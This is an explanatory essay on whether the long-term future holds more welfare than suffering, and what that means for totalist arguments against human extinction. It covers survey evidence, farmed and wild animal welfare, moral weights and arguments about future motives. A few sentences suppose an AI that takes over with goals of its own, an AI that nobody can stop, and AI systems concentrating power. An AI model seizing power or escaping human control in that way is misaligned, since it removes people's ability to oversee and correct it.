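# Is the long-term future net positive? The empirical premise behind totalist arguments against extinction

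## Why the case against extinction depends on whether future lives are good

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One of its best-known theories is the total view, or totalism, according to which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. Welfare (or wellbeing) means how well a life or an experience goes for the being who has it. A totalist thinks it is good to add a good life to the world and bad to add a bad one, however many people already exist.

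Many totalists conclude that human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time, because it would also prevent all future lives. That conclusion rests on the empirical premise that those lives would be good on balance. The philosopher William MacAskill cautiously defends this premise in his book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Some philosophers reject it, and others doubt that anyone can tell whether it is true. A totalist who thought it false would have to conclude that extinction would be an improvement as far as welfare is concerned.

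Calling a life good or bad on balance requires a zero. The neutral point is the level of welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Give lives above it positive numbers and lives below it negative ones, and the value of an outcome with n individuals is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is one individual's lifetime welfare. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of the zero, and this is more than a technical nuisance. If very many lives lie close to the neutral point, a small change in where one puts it can turn a positive sum negative.

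### The argument in numbers

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the most explicit version of the argument. It starts with estimates of how many people there could be. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, with ten billion lives a century, about 10¹⁴ people (a hundred trillion) are still to come. If humanity fills the Milky Way, the figure is 10³⁶, and digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) could raise it to 10⁴⁵.

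Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, so Greaves and MacAskill calculate an expected number of lives by multiplying the population of each possible future by its probability and adding the results. Large futures make up most of this sum even when they are improbable. A 0.01% chance of a fully settled Milky Way alone contributes 10³² lives. They take 10²⁴ as the minimum for any reasonable estimate.

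Now suppose someone lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. Then

10²⁴ expected lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10¹⁶ lives

or ten quadrillion. Even the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁴ gives a million. For comparison, $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives. By Greaves and MacAskill's reckoning, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids adds 300,000 expected lives if the future holds 10²⁴, though only 0.00003 if it holds 10¹⁴.

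All of this counts lives, whereas the total view values welfare. The missing factor is the average welfare, w, of the lives that the lower risk makes possible:

change in expected value = 10²⁴ × 10⁻⁸ × w = 10¹⁶ × w

If the average welfare of future lives is +1, the reduction in risk is worth 10¹⁶ units of welfare. If the average is zero, the reduction benefits only people already alive. If it is −1, the same reduction causes a loss of 10¹⁶ units, and deflecting the asteroid does unprecedented harm. The gain or loss grows with the number of future lives.

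Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assume that people on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare", and they later concede that if the continuation of civilisation would be bad in expectation, lowering the risk of extinction would no longer be good. They respond that one could still try to improve a civilisation that will exist either way, for instance by influencing which goals very powerful AI systems pursue. This gives a reason to care about the far future but doesn't support the case against extinction.

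Earlier writers left the factor implicit. In 2013, Nick Beckstead put humanity's expected lifespan at ten billion years, so that a one-in-a-million cut in risk yields 10,000 more expected years of civilisation. The same year, Nick Bostrom valued a cut of one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million human lives or more. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) quotes both passages and treats years and lives as stand-ins for value, which work only if the years and lives are good. It also splits the premise into two claims: the future's expected value is very large in magnitude, and it is positive. Nearly all of the arithmetic above supports the first claim.

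### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that the future will be good may have any of these in mind:

- Most people alive today have good lives.
- Most people who live in the future will have good lives.
- The sum of welfare over all sentient beings, from now on, will be positive.
- The expected value of the future is positive, where expected value means the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, then summed.

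Good lives today are some evidence that later lives will be good, but only to the extent that present conditions and trends persist. Even if most lives are good, their sum can be negative. If nine people each have a welfare of +1 and a tenth has −20, the total is −11. The sum also includes every sentient being. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include descendants of another species, even non-biological ones, if their moral status is at least comparable to ours, but their calculation leaves out animals.

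The expected value can also differ in sign from the most likely outcome. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 10¹⁴ people live on Earth at +1 each, and a 10% chance that Earth instead holds 10¹⁸ digital minds at −1 each. The future will probably be good, but its expected value is about −10¹⁷ because the bad future has ten thousand times the population. With the signs reversed, the future would probably be bad but have a positive expected value.

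The totalist argument depends on the claim about expected value, taken over all sentient beings. So the w in the formula has to be an average weighted by population, not a plain average across scenarios. Its value therefore depends mostly on the very large futures, which people know least about.

Human extinction need not end sentient life. An engineered pandemic, for example, would be unlikely to kill distantly related animals, as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. A totalist therefore has to compare a world with humanity to the same world without it, which may still contain a great deal of welfare, good or bad.

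### Weights and thresholds

Adding up welfare across species requires moral weights, which specify how much a being's welfare counts compared with a human's. Suppose a mouse and a human feel pains that match in intensity, duration and every other relevant way. On one popular view, which Mogensen associates with Peter Singer, the two pains count equally. Many other philosophers think moral status comes in degrees and would give the human's pain more weight. Animals outnumber people by so much that this choice alone could determine whether the total is positive or negative.

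Some philosophers raise the bar for new lives. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its welfare minus a fixed amount c, the critical level:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

If the critical level c is 3, a person whose lifetime welfare is 2 has a life worth living, but adding that life makes the world worse. If c is zero, the formula is the same as the total view. One reason to set c above zero is to avoid what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, the totalist implication that enough lives barely above neutral would be better than any smaller population of excellent ones. Because MacAskill is uncertain between theories, he arrives at a "low but positive critical level". Plant (2023), reviewing the book in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, treats this as practically the same as the total view.

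A suffering-focused view gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating equally intense happiness. On moderate versions, whether the future is net positive still depends on the evidence. The most extreme version, negative utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by suffering alone, so no amount of happiness could make the future better than an empty one. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that negative utilitarianism would favour painlessly killing every human being. Mogensen observes that the objection, as Smart stated it, overlooks animals, whose suffering might continue or even grow without us.

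### When happy lives add nothing

The totalist premise matters far less to anyone who agrees with Jan Narveson that morality is "in favour of making people happy but indifferent about making happy people". Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would be no loss, however good their lives would have been, because they would never exist to miss anything. MacAskill rejects the intuition; Plant replies that many philosophers, after serious reflection, think it roughly right.

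A closely related view, the procreation asymmetry, holds that adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that this view implies it would be better to let humanity die out, because a few of the billions of future people would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, but the happiness of the others would not count in favor of creating anyone.

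Mogensen argues that the inference fails, using an example with three people (a dash means that the person never exists):

| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 5 | – | – |
| Outcome B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B only adds two lives worth living to A, so on the asymmetry A is not better than B. C is plausibly better than B, since the same three people exist and Csaba gains four units while Beom-seok loses two. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which it is not. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a bad life and a good one. Good lives can evidently cancel the badness of bad ones, even if they never give us a reason to create anyone.

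By a parallel argument, new lives worth living can also neutralise a gain to someone who would have existed anyway. A defender of the asymmetry may therefore have trouble showing that survival is better than extinction, whatever other values survival serves. For such a person, whether too many future lives will fall below the neutral point matters much more than how far the rest rise above it.

### Schopenhauer, Benatar and Parfit

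Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy all sentient life on Earth, instantly and permanently. In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp uses this case to sort people into optimists, who think the impact would be bad overall, pessimists, who think it would be good overall, and agnostics. He argues that the pessimists' position is at least as reasonable as the others, because one can reasonably judge that no amount of happiness would outweigh even an hour of extreme torture, but he does not claim that the pessimists are right.

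In the mid-nineteenth century, Arthur Schopenhauer asked readers of *On the Sufferings of the World* to picture all the misery the sun shines on in its course. He thought they would admit that it would have been much better if the earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. He called life "an unprofitable episode, disturbing the blessed calm of non-existence". His claim is about whether life should ever have begun, and extinction cannot undo the past. As Knutsson (2016) argues in an essay otherwise sympathetic to pessimism, the future could be well worth having even if history as a whole were a mistake.

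David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) is the best-known modern defence of the view that coming into existence is a harm. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, distinguishes two arguments in it, one from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain and one from the appalling quality of human lives. The first argument is that when someone never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Benatar infers that never existing has an advantage over existing and no drawback, so any life that contains any suffering is worse than never existing. If he is right, the totalist premise is false even if surveys find that most people are happy.

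Mogensen replies by comparing two lives, each with two periods. The first has mild pleasure and no pain, with a value of +1 in each period. Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. The second has a value of +5 in one period and −1 in the other. It seems clearly better than the first, so it cannot be worse than never existing, even though it contains some pain. Benatar can avoid this conclusion only by making the strong claim that pain at one time is never worth bearing for greater happiness at another. The reply does not refute Benatar's separate argument about the quality of lives, which, unlike this one, evidence can help us assess.

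Late in his career, Parfit leaned the other way. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) was inclined to believe, from the history he knew, that happiness had exceeded suffering. He teased Schopenhauer for complaining both that life is worse than nothing and that it is soon over, comparing him to Woody Allen's hotel guest who finds the food terrible and the portions small. But Knutsson notes that Parfit called himself only "weakly inclined" to think the past worth it and added that "this may be wishful thinking".

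Parfit was hopeful about the future because he thought the conditions of human life could change. He thought the Buddha and the Greek pessimists could reasonably take those conditions as fixed, but that nobody should after the discovery of anaesthetics, and that people would soon be able to prevent most human suffering. Mogensen calls the discussion "brief and inconclusive" and remarks that Parfit says only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. Parfit is more optimistic in tone in the last volume (2017), where he writes that "we shall increasingly have the power to make life good", though he allows that even wonderful future worlds could fail to justify past suffering.

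Parfit believed that, in practice, it could be enough that the future might be good. If the near future is worth having in itself, later generations can decide whether to go on. This is an appeal to option value, the value of leaving a decision open for later people who may judge it better. Knutsson objects that the extra time also gives people the chance to bring about something far worse than an empty world, through tyranny, competition or an AI that nobody can stop. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Waiting helps only if later people would recognise a bad course and still be able and willing to end it, so totalists still have to estimate how likely good and bad futures are.

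Anyone judging the premise first has to set the neutral point, the moral weights and any critical level or extra weight for suffering, because a total means little without them. The second step is to estimate the balance of welfare today, for animals as well as people. The third is to ask what would make later lives better or worse, and whether MacAskill is right to expect people to aim at good outcomes far more often than bad ones. The last is to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, taking most care over the largest futures, and compare the sum with the value of what would happen on Earth if humanity were gone.

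## How to judge whether the world today contains more good than bad

Estimates of the present balance of good and bad begin with surveys because people, unlike other animals, can report how their lives are going. MacAskill relies on three kinds of survey, which differ mainly in how they identify the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

### Life satisfaction and the missing zero

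Pollsters often use the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. About 5% of the world's population answer 0 or 1, and another 5% answer 2, according to figures MacAskill cites in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*. The ladder doesn't mark a neutral point, so he looked for one elsewhere. Respondents in Ghana and Kenya put it at about 0.6, and a British study by Peasgood and colleagues put it between 1 and 2. Taken at face value, the British result implies that 5 to 10% of people have lives below neutral.

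MacAskill himself calls this "a big if". The British study had only about 70 participants, and interviews with ten people in a second part of the study revealed that some had misunderstood the question. About half the answers implied that no step on the ladder is below neutral, while a significant minority implied that life on step 0 is infinitely bad. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, advise against relying on the study, partly because the paper isn't available anywhere. They collect eight estimates, all on a scale from 0 to 10:

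| What researchers asked about | Neutral point | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life (Peasgood) | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| When people would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
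| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

The average is 2.8, but it mixes answers to very different questions. The 1.26 and the 5.30 come from the same project, the Happier Lives Institute's *Comparability, linearity, and neutrality pilot report*. Questions about death probably put the zero point too low for a totalist's purposes, because someone whose life is going badly may still want to go on living for their children's sake, out of fear of dying, or in the hope that things will improve.

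The right zero point also depends on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, as hedonists think, Dupret and Plant suggest using the midpoint of a happiness scale. If welfare is satisfaction with one's life, perhaps each person gets to decide their own neutral point. These two answers could be consistent if people expect someone with a life satisfaction of 2 to be neither happy nor unhappy on average.

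British data show how much depends on the choice of neutral point. Only about 1% of respondents report a life satisfaction below 2, according to official statistics cited in *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026). About 13% of people aged 16 and over report 5 or below, by the estimate in the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report 2025* (2025). Average life satisfaction is lower worldwide than in Britain, between 5 and 6, so a neutral point of 5.3 would put something like half of humanity below it.

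Researchers have made more progress on whether the steps of such scales are evenly spaced. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) find experimentally that people depart only mildly from equal spacing. The OECD also describes a consensus that self-reported wellbeing is meaningful for policy. But even spacing doesn't show where zero is on a scale.

### Moments people would rather skip

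The psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene used an alternative to the ladder. They contacted people at random moments and asked what they were doing, how long it would last, and whether they would skip to the end of it if this had no bad consequences. The activity would still get done, but they wouldn't experience it. Someone making tea, for example, would go straight to drinking it. If a person would rather not experience a moment, the researchers can treat it as below neutral, so the zero point is based on the participants' own choices.

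The survey, which had 8,500 respondents, is unpublished, but MacAskill describes it in a passage that Herbert Lui quotes in *On developing a taste for problems*. Participants would have skipped about 40% of their lives if they could. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and for more than a tenth of them the bad outweighed the good. If all moments were equally intense, the skipped 40% would have cancelled out two-thirds of the other 60%. The reported figure is lower, so the skipped moments were apparently a little milder than the rest.

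One objection is that skipping measures impatience, since a passenger enjoying the drive to a theme park might still want to skip to the park. MacAskill answers that people skipped a similar share of their day in a smaller study that asked them to look back on it, when they had nothing left to be impatient for. He adds that happier people skip less, which wouldn't happen if people skipped only to get to something better. This second answer is weaker because it shows only that impatience isn't the whole explanation, and some impatience could still make lives look worse than they are.

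The sample may bias the results the other way. Participants were wealthier and better educated than average, and they didn't represent prisoners (0.7% of the US population) or homeless people (0.17%). Groups that small could reverse the total only if their lives were roughly a hundred times as bad as the average life is good. The shortage of poorer people is a bigger problem, since most of humanity is poorer than these participants.

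### Asking people directly

In 2021 Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked people in the United States and India about the balance of happiness and suffering in their lives. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of MacAskill's book, 40% of the American respondents reported more happiness than suffering, 16% reported more suffering, and 44% reported about as much of each. Nine percent wished they had never been born. The Indian figures were similar.

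How good this news is depends on how we value the lives of the 44%. If happiness and suffering count equally, those lives are neutral, and the total is positive unless the unhappy 16% are on average at least two and a half times as far below zero as the happy 40% are above it. If a life needs a clear surplus of happiness to be worth living, 60% of Americans fall short. Many people seem to require such a surplus. Magnus Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* cites experiments in which respondents wanted considerably more happiness than suffering before they would call a life worthwhile.

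Some of the more favorable evidence is less reliable. In one international dataset, 74% of respondents had more positive than negative feelings the day before, and only 18% had more negative ones. MacAskill disregards this result because the measure ignores intensity, so one laugh can offset a day of depression. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. They also list reasons why someone with a bad life might not end it, including obligations to family, fear of hell and the risk of surviving with a serious disability.

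Total human welfare today is probably positive if the neutral point is around 2 or 3, but it could be close to zero if the neutral point is around 5.

### Income and recent trends

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that countries don't become happier as they grow richer. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied, that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and that it tends to rise as countries grow richer. Easterlin still defended his paradox in 2020, arguing that these gains disappear over long periods. Both sides agree that richer people report more satisfaction at any given time, but income is clearly not the only influence. A 2017 study that MacAskill cites found that rural,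 semi-nomadic Himba herders scored higher on life satisfaction than a matched British sample.

The newest surveys give little sign of progress. Since 2020 Britain has had its largest fall in life satisfaction since records began, and England, Wales and Scotland had still not recovered in 2025 (De Neve, Cotofan and colleagues, *2026 UK Wellbeing Report*, 2026). Of the 20 countries that the polling company Ipsos has tracked since 2011, 15 had become less happy by 2025 (Ipsos, *Global attitudes to happiness and quality of life*). But the share of Indians who called themselves happy dropped from 88% to 72% in a single year (Ipsos, *Global Happiness Survey 2026*, 2026). Life in India is unlikely to have changed that much in twelve months, so year-to-year changes in such polls are weak evidence about welfare.

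### Farmed animals

By Brauner and Grosse-Holz's figures from about 2018, there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every human. With eight billion people, that is about 24 to 32 billion land animals, most of them chickens, and about 100 billion fish.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, and they judge the average life there to be worse than no life at all. Breeders have made chickens raised for meat grow so heavy that their joints may hurt for their last two weeks. Many pigs, hens and veal calves can barely move for weeks at a time, and chickens and pigs kept in close confinement injure themselves. Botched slaughter adds to the suffering. American plants scalded about 440,000 chickens alive in 2019, and MacAskill infers that millions die this way worldwide each year. Many farmed fish die before slaughter.

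On the other hand, farmed animals usually have enough food and water, and domestication has lowered their stress levels. Partly for these reasons, not everyone thinks their lives are bad. *Compassion by the Pound* (2011), by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, gives negative ratings to the lives of pigs and caged hens but positive ratings to those of beef cattle, dairy cows, free-range hens and broilers. The broiler rating matters most because there are so many broilers, but it is Norwood's own, and Lusk disagreed with it. Most experts agree with Lusk, which seems reasonable given the physical problems of fast-growing birds.

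### Wild animals

Wild animals far outnumber humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every human there are around 10,000 wild vertebrates, most of them fish, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders.

The main argument that wild animals' lives are bad starts from how they reproduce. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in her lifetime. If the population is stable, about two offspring per pair survive to breed, and nearly all the rest die young from hunger, predators or disease. Small animals, which make up most of the total, tend to reproduce this way. If a life lasts only days and ends painfully, it contains little pleasure to make up for the death. The argument is weaker if most of the young die as eggs or larvae that can't feel anything, or if their deaths are quick.

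The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to settle the question in 1995 with a model of how feelings evolve. In the model, pleasure rewards success and pain punishes failure, and both use up biological resources. Natural selection favours the largest contrast between the two for a given average use of resources. Because failure is much more common than success, intense pain would use more resources overall than equally intense pleasure, so each pain should be milder than each pleasure. Ng concluded that total suffering still exceeds total enjoyment because there are so many failures.

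In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng himself found a mathematical error in the model. Once they corrected it, either suffering or enjoyment could predominate. A simplified example (not theirs) shows why. Suppose one animal in 100 succeeds, and the intensity of a feeling equals the resources spent on it raised to a power a, between 0 and 1. Then

total suffering ÷ total enjoyment = 99^((1 − 2a)/(1 − a))

Nobody has measured anything like *a*. If *a* is one-third, suffering is about ten times as great as enjoyment, but if *a* is two-thirds, enjoyment is 99 times as great as suffering.

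In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that wild animals may often have much better lives than people assume. They doubt that early deaths involve as much suffering as the standard argument for the pessimistic view requires, and they think its proponents overlook everyday pleasures. They concede that, without better ways of measuring welfare in the wild, people are mostly exchanging intuitions.

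MacAskill is unsure whether wild animals have positive welfare on average. But he favours a low positive critical level, and in the notes to *What We Owe the Future* he accepts that wild animals' existence therefore makes the world worse. Even if most of their lives are slightly better than nothing, those lives are very unlikely to reach the critical level.

### How moral weights decide the total

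Combining all this into one total requires moral weights. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest basing them on brain mass, the number of neurons, mental abilities or the probability that an animal is conscious. The Open Philanthropy Project put that probability at 80% for cows. MacAskill uses neuron counts as a rough guide. There is no agreed formula for converting any of these proxies into a weight.

Suppose there are 10,000 fish per human, and that each fish has 10 million neurons while each human has 86 billion. Average welfare, using numbers invented for illustration, is +0.5 for humans and −0.1 for fish.

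| How fish count | Weight of one fish | Contribution of 10,000 fish | Total per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally with humans | 1 | −1,000 | about −1,000 |
| By the square root of neuron count | 1/93 | −10.8 | about −10 |
| By neuron count | 1/8,600 | −0.12 | about +0.4 |

The facts about welfare are the same in every row. The total becomes negative if the weights are the ratio of neurons raised to a power below about 0.84, and nobody has a principled reason to choose 1 rather than 0.8. However, weights can't turn good lives into bad ones. If the fish had a welfare of +0.1, every row would be positive, and if their welfare were −0.5, the total would be negative even when weighting by neuron count.

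Farmed chickens make much less difference under the two neuron-based weightings. A chicken has roughly 200 million neurons, so three chickens per human with a welfare of −1 each would subtract less than 0.01 when weighted by neuron count and about 0.14 when weighted by the square root of that count. Neither is enough to cancel the +0.5, so under these weightings the sign of the total depends mostly on wild animals.

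Brauner and Grosse-Holz found the same reversal when they modelled a civilisation like today's spreading into space. The expected value was positive when they weighted beings by neuron count, because happy humans dominated the total, and negative when they used the square root of neuron count, because suffering wild animals then dominated it. The result could also reverse if they changed several other inputs in which they had little confidence, including insect welfare and the chance that people will eventually improve wild animals' lives.

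Even neuron counts favour humans only if invertebrates are left out. MacAskill acknowledges that including them would make nematodes, tiny roundworms that live in soil and the sea, the only animals worth worrying about. The best-studied species has 302 neurons, but there are perhaps 10²¹ nematodes, so together they would have about 400 times as many neurons as all humans. Even if there were only a 1% chance that nematodes feel anything, and their weight were reduced accordingly, they would still count for four times as much as humanity. Nobody knows whether their lives would be good or bad if they do feel.

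## How to judge whether future lives would be better or worse

Today's balance of welfare is a poor guide to the far future. Humans have had civilisation for about 10,000 years and industry for about 200, whereas life on Earth could continue for another 500 million. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people in the past who tried to predict the far future's welfare would probably have got it wrong, perhaps because they ignored animals or didn't know that there were other planets to settle.

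The mix of beings may change completely. Farmed animals could disappear if meat substitutes become cheap enough. Settlers could take wild animals to other planets or leave them behind. Most minds could be digital.

Past trends offer some guidance. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill distinguished agents, who can reason and change their circumstances, from patients, who are conscious but can't. He thinks life has been getting better for human agents since the Industrial Revolution, while the record is unclear for wild animals and plainly bad for animals on factory farms. He gives the human trend more weight because he expects most beings in the distant future to be agents. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that this depends on nobody creating new powerless beings through some future form of slavery.

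### MacAskill's asymmetry of motives

MacAskill's main argument for optimism is about what people aim at. It has five steps:

1. People sometimes produce good things just because they are good.
2. People rarely produce bad things just because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities were mostly side effects or means to some other end, and sadists may have acted partly to keep power or signal status.
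3. There is a believable story in which humanity reaches eutopia, a near-best future. People survive the most dangerous technologies, deliberate for a long time about what is valuable, and then set out to create it.
4. To reach anti-eutopia, a near-worst future, people would have to get together and decide to make the world as bad as possible, which is very hard to imagine.
5. Eutopia is therefore much more likely than anti-eutopia.

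MacAskill accepts that anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good, but he thinks eutopia's greater likelihood matters more. In *What We Owe the Future*, he cautiously calls this greater likelihood "some reason" to believe that the future has positive expected value. In the interview, he called the argument about motives "very powerful", but he described the evidence on the whole question as "pretty weak" and thought it very plausible that humanity would squander almost all the value it could achieve. Plant fairly describes the chapter's conclusion as speculative.

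Even if all five steps are right, they concern only the two extremes. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) grant the asymmetry of motives but deny that it settles the question, because a moderately bad future could still be the most likely. A totalist also has to count the futures between these extremes, few of which would result from anyone trying to make the whole world good or bad.

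### Parallel, unrelated or opposed preferences

Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave a more general version of the argument in 2018. They compare what future agents will want for the world, beyond their own interests, with what we would want after ideal reflection. Future agents could value what we would value (parallel preferences), care about things we regard as neutral (unrelated preferences), or see value exactly where we see disvalue (opposed preferences).

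Future people who reflect on morality should do it better than we can, because they will probably have more time, knowledge and intelligence, and might even be able to sample other beings' experiences directly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect some overlap between their preferences and the ones we would reach on reflection. If future agents don't reflect, or if an AI with goals of its own takes over, their preferences could be almost anything. But there are so many possible preferences that theirs are very unlikely to be the exact opposite of ours. For example, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would be indifferent to flourishing lives, not opposed to them.

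The case for overlap has weakened since. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from a research group MacAskill works with, argues that people who start with similar values could end up far apart after long reflection, and that many wouldn't want to act on the results. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. These points make parallel preferences less likely, but they don't make opposed preferences more likely.

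Unrelated preferences can still lead to opposed actions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of conservationists, who want to preserve ecosystems. They don't want animals to suffer, but they will often resist people who want to reduce suffering in the wild by changing or removing habitats. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that such disagreements leave plenty of room for compromise, such as improving the animals' lives while keeping the ecosystems. Such compromises work only if someone with bargaining power cares about the animals.

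Even the values most people share today could produce a great deal of suffering. People generally want life to continue and spread, and a civilisation that acted on this wish could multiply miserable lives along with happy ones.

### Factory farming as a test case

Factory farming arose because producers wanted to sell cheap meat and customers wanted to eat it, not because anyone wanted animals to suffer. The animals had no say. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list it with slavery and war as a case in which the side effects outweighed the benefits to those responsible. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and grew to its present size during a century in which many societies extended rights to people they had once excluded. MacAskill's claims about motives are all true of factory farming, but the result is terrible.

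Persson and Savulescu think side effects tend to be harmful because it is easier to break things than to keep them working. An organism or an ecosystem needs many parts to function together, and damage to any one part may ruin the whole. A driver could kill a crowd of people on any day but has no comparable way to save as many. Scientists have built weapons of mass destruction but nothing that does good on the same scale. Because people favour themselves and those close to them, they will also accept large harms to strangers in return for small benefits.

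This explains wars and collapses better than it explains a vast, lasting dystopia. Wars and collapses usually leave fewer people, whereas a populous and miserable future needs someone to keep it running. Factory farming lasts because it is profitable, so the greater danger may be an economy that benefits those in charge while harming everyone else in it.

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much indifference can matter. Suppose one unit of resources produces +1 of welfare if someone uses it to create as much happiness as possible, and −1 if someone uses it to create as much suffering as possible. Let *a* be the share of resources that goes to the first purpose, *m* the share that goes to the second, and *s* the average welfare that each remaining unit produces by accident. Then

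net welfare per unit of resources = a − m + (1 − a − m) × s

Even if altruists control 1% of resources and sadists only 0.01%, the total is negative if *s*, the average value everyone else produces per unit of resources, is below about −0.01. The total is about +0.009 if *s* is −0.001, and about −0.09 if *s* is −0.1. Knowing that malice is rare therefore does almost nothing to settle whether the total is positive. That depends on how efficiently altruists can create happiness compared with how much suffering everyone else causes unintentionally.

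Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic about that comparison. They suggest that the happiness of minds designed for it might be orders of magnitude greater, per unit of resources, than the incidental happiness or suffering of minds designed for work. They also think a little concern could prevent a lot of suffering, since people can often avoid causing it without giving up much. They judge the expected value of a spacefaring future to be positive on most moral views that give weight to welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

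Factory farming only partly supports this hope. Meat substitutes may eventually make factory farming obsolete, and most people express concern for farmed animals. But when Brauner and Grosse-Holz wrote, meat consumption per person had been rising for more than 50 years. They also note that indirect questioning suggests people care less than they claim to. Better technology could end factory farming but also make other harmful practices profitable.

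### Rulers, threats and competition

MacAskill's asymmetry is about how common different motives are, but a future ruler's motives could matter more than everyone else's. MacAskill himself warns that advanced AI could concentrate enormous power in a single company or country, or in AI systems. If one person gained that much power, the rarity of sadists in the general population would offer little reassurance, because people who fight their way to absolute power aren't a random sample. A dictator with life-extending technology might also never have to give up power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reasonably regard malicious and very powerful regimes as improbable, but futures with such regimes are among the few in which someone might deliberately inflict suffering on a huge scale.

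Threats could have a similar result without any sadism. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) describes someone threatening to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival hands over resources. This is compatible with MacAskill's premise, because the torture would be only a means to an end, but the person would have a reason to make the threat as horrible as possible.

One reply is that agents could commit in advance to ignoring threats. Another is that those who make successful threats rarely need to carry them out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that such conflicts would probably use few resources, because they hurt everyone involved. But rational parties sometimes fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all, and a small amount of suffering optimised for intensity could outweigh a large amount of ordinary happiness.

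Competition could also reduce concern for others. If groups that spend resources on strangers lose ground to groups that don't, the groups that expand fastest may end up controlling the future. Forethought describes this as a risk that humanity won't choose its future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that concern for others would survive to a considerable degree. Altruists may even have an advantage, because people who care about later generations have more reason to save and invest. But saving and investing would be just as useful to fanatics, or to people who want to make as many copies of themselves as possible.

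### Anthis's paired arguments

Anthis sets out the arguments on both sides instead of defending one of them. Five of his arguments for optimism have a close counterpart on the pessimistic side:

| Subject | Reason to expect a good future | Reason to expect a bad future |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease, poverty and oppression have declined | Humans have a very bad record of harming each other and animals |
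| Intentions | People tend to want good more than bad, and technology helps them get it | People want power, status and novelty, often at others' expense |
| Evolution | Selection can favour altruism and self-sacrifice | Selection tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Power | Beings that can suffer may usually be able to protect themselves | Beings that can suffer may usually be powerless |
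| Bargaining | Cooperation benefits those who take part | Suffering is useful as a threat |

He adds that future beings might discover moral truths and act on them, but that people might also stay unhappy however rich they become, as some do now.

The same facts can support either side. Nobody intends the suffering on factory farms, so it is not evidence that people want to do harm. But people know about it and could stop it, so Anthis also lists it as evidence that human intentions produce harm. The disagreement is about whether people are likely to stop tolerating a harm and prevent it once prevention is easy.

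Anthis scored each argument, then combined his own scores and other people's by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and it was almost never highly positive. These percentages show how much the answer changes with the weights and the method, not how likely the future is to be bad. Anthis advises readers to be very skeptical of all such estimates.

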